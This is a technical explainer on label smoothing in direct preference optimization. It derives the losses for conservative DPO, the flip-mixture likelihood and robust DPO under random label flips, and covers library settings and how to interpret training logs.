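# Label smoothing and conservative objectives in direct preference optimization

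## What does DPO assume about its labels, and what does a wrong label do?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues presented it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then repeatedly sample responses from the language model and adjust it until they score well. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on a fixed dataset with one loss function. Developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, among the models that went through a DPO stage, though he thinks the method can produce a good model but not the best one.

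Plain DPO treats every recorded preference as certain, although some are wrong. Label smoothing, a standard remedy in classification, instead trains towards a probability slightly below 1. Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing to the DPO loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a related modification of that loss, sets a finite target for how far training separates the two responses.

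### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one labelled preferred (y_w) and the other rejected (y_l). The label may come from a person or from a strong language model, which Lambert notes is now more common. Training starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and the model being trained is the policy π. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model treated as a probability distribution over responses.

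DPO also needs an account of where comparisons come from, and it borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. No finite difference gives 100%, a detail that matters a good deal later on.

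RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward after a deduction: β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. This problem has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead of the policy, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Since Z depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is β times the log-ratio gap

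g = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

The product m = βg is the reward margin, the difference in implied reward between the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(m) is then the implied preference probability, the chance that the trained model assigns to the labelled preference being the true one. DPO minimizes its negative logarithm:

L = −log σ(m).

At the start of training the policy equals its reference, so g = 0, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a gap of 20, so training must multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The loss depends only on this gap. As Lambert points out, training can therefore lower the loss while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

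### A gradient that never reaches zero

The derivative of log σ(m) is σ′(m)/σ(m), and σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). Hence

dL/dm = −(1 − σ(m)).

The size of this derivative, 1 − σ(m), weights the update that raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.007 at a margin of 5 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. It is above zero at every finite margin, so each further pass over the pair widens the margin a little more. If we treat the margin as a free number that follows this gradient continuously from zero, it satisfies m + e^m = t + 1 after training time t. For large t it grows like log t, without bound.

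The loss has a minimum at a finite margin when a pair has labels in both directions. Let η be the pair's true preference probability, the chance that a randomly chosen judge favours y₁ over y₂. With unlimited labels for the pair, the average loss is −η log σ(m) − (1 − η) log σ(−m), where m now measures y₁ against y₂. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the minimum, m = log(η/(1 − η)). At η = 0.8 the margin stops growing at 1.39, because the one label in five that favours y₂ pushes it back down. Preference datasets usually have only one label or a handful per pair, so they seldom include these opposing labels. The loss for a pair with a single label is the same as for a pair with η = 1.

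### Why β does not help when preferences are deterministic

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out how this affects the policy. The KL penalty is meant to keep the trained model close to its reference. But if every judge prefers y_w, the Bradley–Terry model can produce the required probability of 1 only from an infinite difference in reward. The exact solution above then gives the rejected response probability zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty constrains the policy less as preferences get closer to deterministic.

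The case of one prompt with two possible responses shows it in numbers. Let the reference policy give each response probability 1/2, and let p be the trained probability of the preferred one. The reference terms cancel, which leaves g = log(p/(1 − p)) and

L = log(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^β).

For any positive β, this expression falls as p rises, and it approaches zero only as p approaches 1. The table gives the probability assigned to the rejected response, 1 − p, at a given margin during training.

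| β | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |

A large β keeps the policy closer to its reference at any given margin, but it doesn't limit the margin, so every row eventually goes to zero.

Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples can look unanimous even when the true preference is not. Azar and colleagues use the example of a true preference of 0.8. A single label will favour the preferred response 80% of the time, and three independent labels will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The optimum for such data is the same as for a unanimous preference. They also ran a small experiment with three possible responses and one recorded preference for each pair, which together ranked the responses consistently.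 A policy with three parameters, trained for 18,000 steps, ended up always giving the top response at every β they tried.

RLHF fits its reward model to the same data, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids the same fault because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards that would fit the data best. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

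How much of this applies to large language models is debatable. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of the result. If no response appears in more than one pair, and each response has its own free parameter, then the gap for every training pair goes to infinity at every optimum, for every β above zero. They concede that this setting is simplistic, but argue that models with billions of parameters and about one label per pair are not so far from it. In practice, training stops while the gap is still finite, and Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a safeguard. But the length of the run is then what limits the gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

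### Random flips

Up to here each label has been a fair draw from η, even when it went against the majority. To add outright errors, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, take over the standard noise model from classification. Chance reverses each label with probability ε, the flip rate, regardless of what the pair contains. A dataset then shows y₁ as the preferred response with probability

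q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)η.

The flip rate ε must be below 1/2. At 1/2, q equals 1/2 for every pair and the labels carry no information. Below that, q is on the same side of 1/2 as η but closer to 1/2, since q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(η − 1/2).

With enough labels per pair, random flips shrink DPO's margins but leave its ranking of the responses intact. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the implied preference probability at DPO's optimum is q instead of η, an error of 2ε|η − 1/2|. If η = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the preference probability in the dataset, q, is 0.68, and the optimal margin drops from 1.39 to 0.75. The error is largest for the clearest preferences. At the same flip rate, a unanimous preference falls to 0.8, while one of 0.6 falls only to 0.56.

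A single flip rate is a simplification. Qu and colleagues allow two rates, one for each direction of the true preference, and let both vary from pair to pair; their formula reduces to q when the two are equal. Even in the simple model, no amount of label data is enough to separate η from the flip rate. A q of 0.68 could come from η = 0.8 with a fifth of the labels flipped, or from η = 0.68 with none flipped.

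The ambiguity matters because a reversed label and a close call need different treatment. A reversed label names the response that most judges would reject. In a close call, η is near 0.5 and either label is about equally likely, so flipping the label corrects nothing. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) treat ties as a third kind of pair, alongside clean and flipped ones, arguing that a tie should not push the model strongly in either direction.

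Annotation data suggest that much apparent label noise comes from pairs whose responses are close in quality. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared expert and crowd annotators on MultiPref, a dataset in which two people from each group judged every pair. On the 2,885 items where each group agreed internally, the two groups gave different labels on 23.6% but chose opposite winners on only 9.2%. In the other disagreements, one group chose a winner and the other a tie. Items with internal agreement are easier, so Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a 2026 study of preference evaluation, reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% when the two models are nearly even.

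Published noise estimates are higher. Liang and colleagues cite estimates of 20% to 40% for preference noise, and *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports of more than 25% inconsistent feedback in Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. These figures can't be taken directly as ε, because when η is 0.7, three labels in ten contradict the majority even if none were flipped.

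### What a flipped pair does

Suppose the model has already learned, from other data, to rank a pair correctly with a margin of 3. A correct label on that pair has a gradient weight of 1 − σ(3), or 0.05, and changes almost nothing. If the label is reversed, the margin enters the loss as −3 and the weight is 0.95, about twenty times as large. In general, the ratio is e^m for a margin of m, so it grows with the model's confidence in the correct order.

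When a pair has many labels, this imbalance determines the optimum. If the true preference is unanimous and 20% of labels are flipped, there are four correct labels for each wrong one, and their gradients cancel where e^m = 4, at a margin of 1.39. If a pair's only label is flipped, no correct label offsets it. Training then reduces the correct margin at close to full weight and goes on to increase the margin in the wrong direction with no stopping point. A real network falls between these cases because its pairs share parameters, so correctly labelled pairs of a similar kind counteract the change.

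Rafailov and colleagues deliberately give more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. A version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. The design assumes that the label is right when the model and the label conflict. Liang and colleagues call the weighting aggressive because the conflict may itself be a sign of a bad label, and DPO makes a larger update in response.

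Fujisawa and colleagues measure the effect with the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that describes how far a small amount of contamination shifts the fitted parameters. In DPO, the influence of a flipped pair approaches a non-zero constant as the model ranks the pair more firmly against its label, so the damage is bounded but does not disappear, however implausible the label. DPO therefore lacks the property statisticians call "redescending", in which the influence of an extreme outlier falls back to zero.

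A high loss does not reliably identify a flipped pair. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a model must be to its DPO optimum before a correctly labelled pair is sure to have a lower loss than a flipped one. With a flip rate of 30% and true preferences of 60%, the model's implied probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimal values, which is hard to achieve during training.

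## What does conservative DPO change, and where does it stop?

Conservative DPO (cDPO) artificially supplies the opposing labels that would give DPO a finite optimal margin and that most datasets lack. It counts each pair mostly as recorded and a little in reverse. Let s be the assumed rate, a number between 0 and 0.5 that the trainer chooses. The loss on one pair is then

L_s(m) = −(1 − s) log σ(m) − s log σ(−m).

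The first term is the ordinary DPO loss with weight 1 − s. The second is the DPO loss on the same pair with the responses swapped, since swapping them reverses the sign of m. Setting s = 0 gives plain DPO, while s = 0.1 has the same effect as training on ten copies of every pair, one of them with its label reversed. The target for the implied preference probability σ(m) drops from 1 to a soft target of 1 − s.

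### The stopping margin

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), and the derivative of log σ(−m) is −σ(m). Hence

dL_s/dm = −(1 − s)(1 − σ(m)) + sσ(m) = σ(m) − (1 − s).

With its sign reversed, this derivative is the weight on the pair's update. Chowdhury and colleagues write the weight as (1 − s)σ(−m) − sσ(m), which simplifies to 1 − s − σ(m). While the implied probability is below 1 − s, the weight is positive, and the update favours the preferred response as in DPO. Above 1 − s the weight turns negative and the update runs backwards, lowering the log-probability of the preferred response and raising that of the rejected one. The two regimes meet where σ(m) = 1 − s, at the margin

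m* = log((1 − s)/s).

The second derivative, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), is positive everywhere, so the loss has no other minimum. The table lists the stopping margin for several values of s, the corresponding log-ratio gap at β = 0.1, and the loss at that margin.

| s | Stopping margin m* | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 | Loss at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 0.199 |
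| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.611 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.673 |

Any s above zero replaces an infinite optimum with a finite one. When s is small, halving it raises the optimum by only about 0.7. At s = 0.5 the optimum is zero, where training begins, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

Conservative DPO sets the same optimal margin for every pair. With s = 0.1, a near-tie and a clear-cut case that each have one label both have their optimum at 2.20, although a well-informed trainer would want a much smaller margin for the near-tie.

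With the stop, the end point also depends on β, unlike in plain DPO with one-sided labels. The final log-ratio gap is m*/β, so a larger β means a smaller final gap. In the earlier example of one prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, setting s = 0.1 leaves the rejected response with a probability of 0.45 at β = 10, 0.1 at β = 1 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at β = 0.1. The last is hardly different from the zero that plain DPO approaches at every β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, before training reaches the stop.

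A short training run may end before the stopping point has much effect. The table compares the margins after the same training time t, again assuming that the margin is a free variable that starts at zero and follows its gradient continuously.

| Training time t | DPO | cDPO, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 2.90 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 2.20 |

At t = 5, smoothing has slowed the growth of the margin, but the margin is still well below 2.20 under both losses. With s = 0.01, the difference between the two margins is small even at t = 100, when the cDPO margin is 4.11. If light smoothing appears to have no effect, training may have stopped too early for the margins to separate.

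### The same deduction from every pair

Since σ(−m)/σ(m) = e^(−m), log σ(−m) equals log σ(m) − m. Substituting this into the loss gives

L_s(m) = −log σ(m) + s·m.

cDPO is plain DPO plus a linear penalty on the reward margin. Over a dataset, the average cDPO loss is the average DPO loss plus s times the average margin.

The penalty cDPO adds to the DPO loss is linear in the margin m, so its slope is the same for every pair. DPO gives a pair the weight 1 − σ(m), and cDPO gives it 1 − σ(m) − s. cDPO subtracts s whether or not the label is right and whether or not the model's ranking matches it, so it doesn't single out the pairs that are likely to be mislabeled.

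The table shows how strongly the label pushes the margin up (+) or down (−) for two pairs, one labeled correctly and one with a flipped label, with s = 0.1 for cDPO. Each margin is measured in the true direction, so a positive margin means a correct ranking.

| True margin | Correct label, DPO | Correct label, cDPO | Flipped label, DPO | Flipped label, cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.99 | −0.89 |
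| 3 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.95 | −0.85 |
| 2.20 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.80 |
| 1 | +0.27 | +0.17 | −0.73 | −0.63 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| −2.20 | +0.90 | +0.80 | −0.10 | 0 |

When the model already ranks two pairs correctly, one with a correct label and one with a flipped label, smoothing weakens the correct label's gradient proportionally more. At a true margin of 1, the flipped label's gradient is 2.7 times as large as the correct label's under DPO and 3.7 times as large under cDPO. At a margin of 3, the flipped label's gradient under cDPO is still about 90% of its size under DPO, while the correct label's gradient no longer supports the ranking.

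cDPO helps once the model has started to follow the wrong label. If a pair's only label is flipped and no other pair interferes, cDPO stops lowering the true margin at −2.20, whereas DPO would keep lowering it without limit. The model still ranks the pair wrongly, giving the worse response a 90% chance of being the better one.

Smoothing does little to delay the error caused by a flipped label. Starting from a correct margin of 3, training on a flipped label erases the correct ranking after about 4.0 units of training time under DPO and about 4.6 under cDPO. The main protection is still the influence of similar, correctly labelled pairs.

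Updates from similar pairs can also push a pair's margin past the stop, and the pair's own loss pulls it back only weakly. At large margins, −log σ(m) is almost flat, so the loss rises almost linearly with slope s. With s = 0.1, the backward pull has a weight of only 0.09 at a margin of 5 and can never exceed 0.1, while the forward pull on a pair below the stop can be as large as 0.9. Individual margins can therefore settle well above m*, particularly for easy pairs that resemble many others.

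A different loss, based on the same assumption about noise, does discount suspicious labels. If each label has probability s of being reversed, the model's probability for a recorded label is (1 − s)σ(m) + sσ(−m), and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound on this loss using Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

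The cDPO bound and the original mixture loss give very different weights to a pair whose label the model firmly disagrees with. At s = 0.1 and a recorded margin of −3, the mixture loss gives the pair a weight of 0.26, while cDPO gives it 0.85. At a margin of −5, the mixture-loss weight falls to 0.05 and the cDPO weight rises to 0.89. However, the mixture loss has no stopping margin. It keeps falling towards −log(1 − s) as the recorded margin grows, so it has the same unbounded optimum as plain DPO.

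### From classifiers to preference pairs

Label smoothing dates from image classification in the mid-2010s. A classifier whose target is a probability of exactly 1 can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, and DPO with one-sided labels has the same problem. Chowdhury and colleagues cite Müller and colleagues, who in 2019 studied smoothing as a way to reduce overfitting to noisy labels.

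Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied the idea to preference pairs in a 2023 note, and Chowdhury and colleagues credit him with the name "conservative DPO". They also report that Wang and colleagues used the same loss in 2024 to train the separate reward model in RLHF, and that the result outperformed ordinary RLHF on noisy preferences. In that reward model's loss, m is the difference between the scores for the two responses, with no β and no reference policy, so the stop applies to the scores themselves. Smoothing is therefore a deliberate form of the reward-model regularization that Azar and colleagues suggested protects RLHF from infinite rewards.

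The move from classifiers to preference pairs left two conventions for the strength of smoothing. In classification with K classes, a strength of α usually means giving the labelled class a weight of 1 − α and then spreading α evenly over all K classes, including the labelled one. A preference pair has two classes, "first response better" and "second response better". The labelled one therefore receives 1 − α/2 and the other receives α/2, so

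s = α/2.

A classification recipe with α = 0.1 corresponds to s = 0.05 and a stopping margin of 2.94. Using 0.1 directly as s in a cDPO loss doubles the intended smoothing and lowers the stopping margin to 2.20. The labels lose all influence at α = 1, which corresponds to s = 0.5.

### Settings in current software

Training libraries usually call the setting `label_smoothing`, use the s convention and leave smoothing off by default. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* page for torchtune, a fine-tuning library, lists defaults of 0.0 for smoothing and 0.1 for β. The published source code computes the two-term loss above, with weights 1 − s and s. According to OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, values strictly between 0 and 0.5 turn on cDPO. Baseten's *Loss functions*, which documents a commercial training service, gives a default of 0.0 and a range that includes 0.5, although training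 at 0.5 would do nothing useful.

TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, needs more care because its documentation has changed. For version 0.9.4, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* described cDPO as a DPO variant that assumes noisy labels, and told users to switch it on by setting `label_smoothing` between 0 and 0.5. Hugging Face kept this advice in a later edition, from before version 0.29, where cDPO has its own section and `label_smoothing` defaults to 0.0, which leaves cDPO off.

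The current documentation no longer mentions cDPO. Hugging Face still lists `label_smoothing` with a default of 0.0, but describes its use only in two other losses:

- In robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the loss on the reversed pair where cDPO adds it, the setting is the probability that a label is flipped. It must be at least 0 and below 0.5, and the typical value is 0.1.
- In EXO, a loss based on a reversed form of the KL divergence, the setting must be above 0, and the recommended value is 0.001.

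A user can't tell from this description whether the setting still changes TRL's default loss. Users therefore need to check an old cDPO script before relying on it with a new version, especially since Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* explains that the developers spread breaking changes across the releases leading up to version 1.0. Copying the full recipe that sets the value to 0.1 in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* isn't safe either, because it also selects the "robust" loss and so trains with rDPO instead of cDPO.

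The linear-penalty identity provides a simple test of whether a library applies cDPO. The test compares the loss on one batch with smoothing off to the loss on the same batch with `label_smoothing` set to s, without updating the model in between. If the library applies cDPO, the second loss differs from the first by exactly s times the average margin. The test requires a partly trained model, because at the start every margin is zero and the two losses are equal.

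TRL's configuration also has a `label_smoothing_factor` setting, which comes from Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer, where it smooths ordinary class labels under the α convention. Despite the similar name, it is not the s of cDPO.

### Reading the training logs

Smoothing changes the scale of the loss, so loss values from runs with different s are not comparable. All runs start at log 2, or 0.693, whatever the value of s. The lowest loss that a run can reach is

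−(1 − s) log(1 − s) − s log s,

the entropy of the soft target. At s = 0.1 this minimum is 0.325, whereas the plain DPO loss can approach zero. Suppose two runs both report a loss of 0.35, and every pair within a run has the same margin. The margin is then 0.87 in the plain DPO run and 1.5 in the run with s = 0.1, so the smoothed run has separated the responses further at the same loss. At s = 0.4 the loss can fall by only 0.02 in the whole of training, and a nearly flat curve is no sign of failure.

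A model that is very confident in the recorded labels can have a higher smoothed loss than an untrained one. With s = 0.1 and a margin of 10 on every pair, the plain DPO loss is almost zero, but the cDPO loss is 1.00.

A trainer can compare runs on a common scale by subtracting s times the average margin, which TRL logs as `rewards/margins`, from the cDPO loss. This leaves the plain DPO loss. At the stop for s = 0.1, it is 0.325 − 0.220 = 0.105, the DPO loss for an implied probability of 0.9. On training pairs this comparison favours the unsmoothed run, since only that run minimizes the plain loss. TRL also logs `rewards/accuracies`, the share of pairs that the model ranks as labelled. This share depends only on the sign of each margin, so smoothing doesn't change its scale.

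You can also tell from the logged margins whether a run has reached the stopping point. Hugging Face's logged rewards already include β, so the plateau doesn't depend on it. On pairs that the model can fit individually, the average margin should level off near 2.20 for s = 0.1 and near 1.39 for s = 0.2. Under plain DPO it should keep rising slowly. During the first pass through the data, the logged margins come from pairs the model has not yet trained on, so the plateau should appear only in later passes, if at all. TRL makes three passes by default.

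An average below m* may mean that the run was too short or that similar pairs carry conflicting labels. An average at m* shows only that the model has fitted the recorded labels. A memorized pair with a flipped label contributes the same 2.20 as a correctly labeled one, because the log measures each margin in the direction of its label.

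## What flip rate does each loss assume?

If a trainer knows the flip rate exactly and enters it as s in the cDPO loss, training would not recover the true preferences, even with unlimited labels. It would end up further from them than plain DPO, because cDPO in effect flips some of the labels a second time. The flip-mixture likelihood, from which Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO, and their robust DPO (rDPO) instead use the flip rate to undo the flips.

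### One pair, four optima

Take a pair with a very large number of labels, and let m be the margin of y₁ over y₂. Random flips leave a share q = ε + (1 − 2ε)η of the labels in favour of y₁. If the loss on each of these labels is F(m), the loss on each of the others is F(−m), and the average is

qF(m) + (1 − q)F(−m).

A flexible model with unlimited data would reach the margin that minimizes this average. For example, let η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, with s = 0.2 wherever a loss needs an assumed rate, so q = 0.74. The clean margin, which DPO would learn from unflipped labels, is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

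For plain DPO, F is L(m) = −log σ(m). Qu and colleagues derive that the minimum under noisy labels is at log(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.05 here. DPO treats the recorded 74% as the true preference, so it assumes a flip rate of zero.

Under cDPO, a label for y₁ contributes (1 − s)L(m) + sL(−m), and a label for y₂ contributes the reverse. The total weight on L(m) is therefore

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s = s + (1 − 2s)q.

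This is the formula that turned η into q, applied to q. In the example it gives 0.644 and a margin of 0.59. Plain DPO would give the same result if its training labels had gone through two rounds of random flips, with a combined flip rate of ε + s − 2εs, which is 32% here.

The flip-mixture loss is

−log[(1 − s)σ(m) + sσ(−m)].

The bracket is the model's probability for the recorded label. When the label favours y₁, it equals s + (1 − 2s)σ(m), and the average loss is lowest when this equals q. The implied preference probability is therefore σ(m) = (q − s)/(1 − 2s), which equals η when s = ε.

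The rDPO loss is

R_s(m) = [(1 − s)L(m) − sL(−m)] / (1 − 2s).

Averaged over the noisy labels, it weights L(m) by (q − s)/(1 − 2s) and L(−m) by (1 − q − s)/(1 − 2s). In the example, these weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the same as for the clean data.

| Loss | Margin that minimizes the average loss | Example | Implied preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log[q/(1 − q)] | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| cDPO | log[q′/(1 − q′)], with q′ = s + (1 − 2s)q | 0.59 | 0.644 |
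| Flip mixture | log[(q − s)/(1 − q − s)] | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | log[(q − s)/(1 − q − s)] | 2.20 | 0.90 |

All four margins are positive, so all four losses rank the responses correctly. A trainer can also make up for small margins by lowering β, since the log-ratio gap is m/β. At β = 0.1 the clean margin of 2.20 gives a gap of 22, and cDPO reaches the same gap at β = 0.027. But no single β corrects the gap for every pair. With the same two β values, a close call with η = 0.6 gets a gap of 5.3 under cDPO and 4.1 under clean DPO. Flips and smoothing shrink the margins of clear preferences most, so lowering β to restore those gaps makes the gaps for weak preferences too large.

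The cDPO optimum is correct only when the flip rate satisfies (1 − 2s)(1 − 2ε) = 1, which gives ε = −s/(1 − 2s), or −1/3 at s = 0.2. A negative flip rate means the labels are more one-sided than the true preference. At ε = −1/3, a pair with η = 0.8 has q = 1. Random errors can't produce such data, but small samples often do, since a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. cDPO is therefore better suited to data with too few labels than to data with wrong ones.

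### When 1 − s is the right target

There is a setting in which the cDPO target is exactly right. Suppose every pair has one response that is certainly better, so η is either 0 or 1. Suppose also that the trainer has no reason to favour either response before seeing the label, and that chance reverses labels at rate s. By Bayes' rule, the labelled response is then the better one with probability

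(1 − s)·½ / [(1 − s)·½ + s·½] = 1 − s.

Here the soft target expresses uncertainty about one pair after one label. More labels for the same pair would reduce that uncertainty, but cDPO cannot account for this. Suppose s = 0.2 and eight of ten labels favour y₁. Each label multiplies the odds of the response it favours by 4, so the six surplus labels for y₁ make the odds 4,096 to 1, a margin of 8.3. The cDPO loss on those ten labels is lowest at a margin of 0.75.

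The assumption of an even prior also fails once the model has learned from other pairs. If the model already gives y₁ a 90% chance of being better, a label for y₁ raises this to 97%. A label for y₂ lowers it to 69%, so that label has only a 31% chance of being right. cDPO sets a target of 80% for the recorded preference in both cases.

The flip-mixture loss does make this adjustment. Its weight on a pair's update works out as

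c(m) − σ(m), where c(m) = (1 − s)σ(m) / [(1 − s)σ(m) + sσ(−m)].

The quantity c(m) is the probability that the recorded label is correct, given the model's current preference probability and the assumed flip rate. Replacing c(m) with the constant 1 − s gives the cDPO weight. When training starts, the margin is zero and the preference probability is 0.5, so the two losses have the same gradient, 0.5 − s. Their gradients differ once the margin is nonzero. *RE-PO*, a recent preference-training method, also infers the probability that each label is correct. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating these probabilities and refitting the model.

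### How the mixture loss and its bound diverge

Written out, the step from the mixture to cDPO by Jensen's inequality is

log[(1 − s)σ(m) + sσ(−m)] ≥ (1 − s) log σ(m) + s log σ(−m).

Reversing the signs turns the left side into the mixture loss and the right side into the cDPO loss, so the cDPO loss is never smaller than the mixture loss. For s between 0 and 0.5, they are equal only when σ(m) = σ(−m), which happens at a margin of zero. With s = 0.2, the mixture loss is 0.26 and the cDPO loss is 0.65 at a margin of 3, while at −3 they are 1.48 and 2.45. A low cDPO loss guarantees a low mixture loss, but the gap between them widens as the margin moves away from zero, so minimizing the cDPO loss instead of the mixture loss pulls the margin towards zero.

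Chowdhury and colleagues object that both losses are biased, because neither equals the DPO loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips. For the mixture, this bias does not change the optimum. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues proved the general result for classifiers in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016). Their "forward correction" applies the known noise to the model's predictions before comparing them with the labels, and its minimizer on noisy data is the same as the original loss's minimizer on clean data. The flip mixture is the two-class case of this correction. rDPO is the two-class case of their "backward correction", which corrects the losses instead of the predictions. In their experiments on image and text classification, the forward correction did better than the backward one, even though only the backward one is unbiased.

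The difference shows in the gradient weights. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the mixture likelihood with a flip rate that varies from pair to pair. They show that its weight is the DPO weight multiplied by

(1 − 2s)σ(m) / [(1 − 2s)σ(m) + s].

This factor reduces the weight of labels that the model firmly disagrees with. cDPO subtracts s from the DPO weight, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO adds s/(1 − 2s) to it. The table gives all four weights at s = 0.2, with the margin measured in the direction of the recorded label.

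| Recorded margin | DPO | cDPO | Flip mixture | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 1.33 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The mixture and rDPO have the same optimum for the average loss, but the mixture gives a suspicious label little weight while rDPO gives it a lot. At a recorded margin of −5, the rDPO weight is more than sixty times the mixture weight. If the label is correct and the model is wrong, the mixture therefore does almost nothing to correct the model. At s = 0.2, the mixture weight peaks at an implied probability of one third and falls off on either side, so the loss isn't convex, and a pair that starts out badly misranked can stay that way for a long time. This is less likely early in training, because DPO starts with a margin of zero on every pair.

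### How rDPO cancels the flips

The rDPO loss is unbiased, and the proof takes only a few lines. Consider a pair with the clean label y₁. With probability 1 − ε the dataset shows this label and the loss is R_s(m). With probability ε it shows the reverse and the loss is R_s(−m). The average is

[(1 − ε − s)L(m) + (ε − s)L(−m)] / (1 − 2s).

When the assumed flip rate s equals the true rate ε, the second term disappears and the first becomes L(m), the DPO loss on the clean label. If s is below ε, rDPO behaves like plain DPO on data with a smaller flip rate, (ε − s)/(1 − 2s). For example, if s is 10% and ε is 20%, this smaller rate is 12.5%.

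At a true margin of 3 with ε = s = 0.2, the rDPO loss is −0.95 on a correct label and 4.05 on a flipped one. With four correct labels for each flipped one, the rDPO loss averages 0.049, which equals the DPO loss on clean labels at that margin. The plain DPO loss on the same noisy labels averages 0.65.

The effect of flipped labels cancels in the gradients in the same way. For a pair with a unanimous true preference, flipped labels reduce DPO's average push towards the better response from 1 − σ(m) to 1 − σ(m) − ε. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every update. This addition pushes the right way on a fraction 1 − ε of the labels and the wrong way on the rest, so on average it adds exactly ε and restores the clean push. cDPO instead subtracts s from the weight, which makes its average push weaker than DPO's by s(1 − 2ε).

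Chowdhury and colleagues point out that rDPO makes larger updates than DPO whether the label is correct or flipped, so it is better only on average. When a label is flipped, rDPO moves the model further in the wrong direction than DPO does.

They quantify the spread with the variance. Without the divisor 1 − 2s, which has no effect on the minimizer, the rDPO loss on a pair has variance

ε(1 − ε)[L(m) − L(−m)]².

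Since L(m) − L(−m) = −m, the variance is ε(1 − ε)m². Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that it is bounded as long as the model's margins are. With the divisor restored and s = ε, the standard deviation is |m| times √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε). This multiplier is 0.38 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.67 at 20% and 2.4 at 40%. The standard deviation of the gradient weight equals the multiplier, whatever the margin. For plain DPO on the same labels, the multiplier is √(ε(1 − ε)), which never exceeds 0.5.

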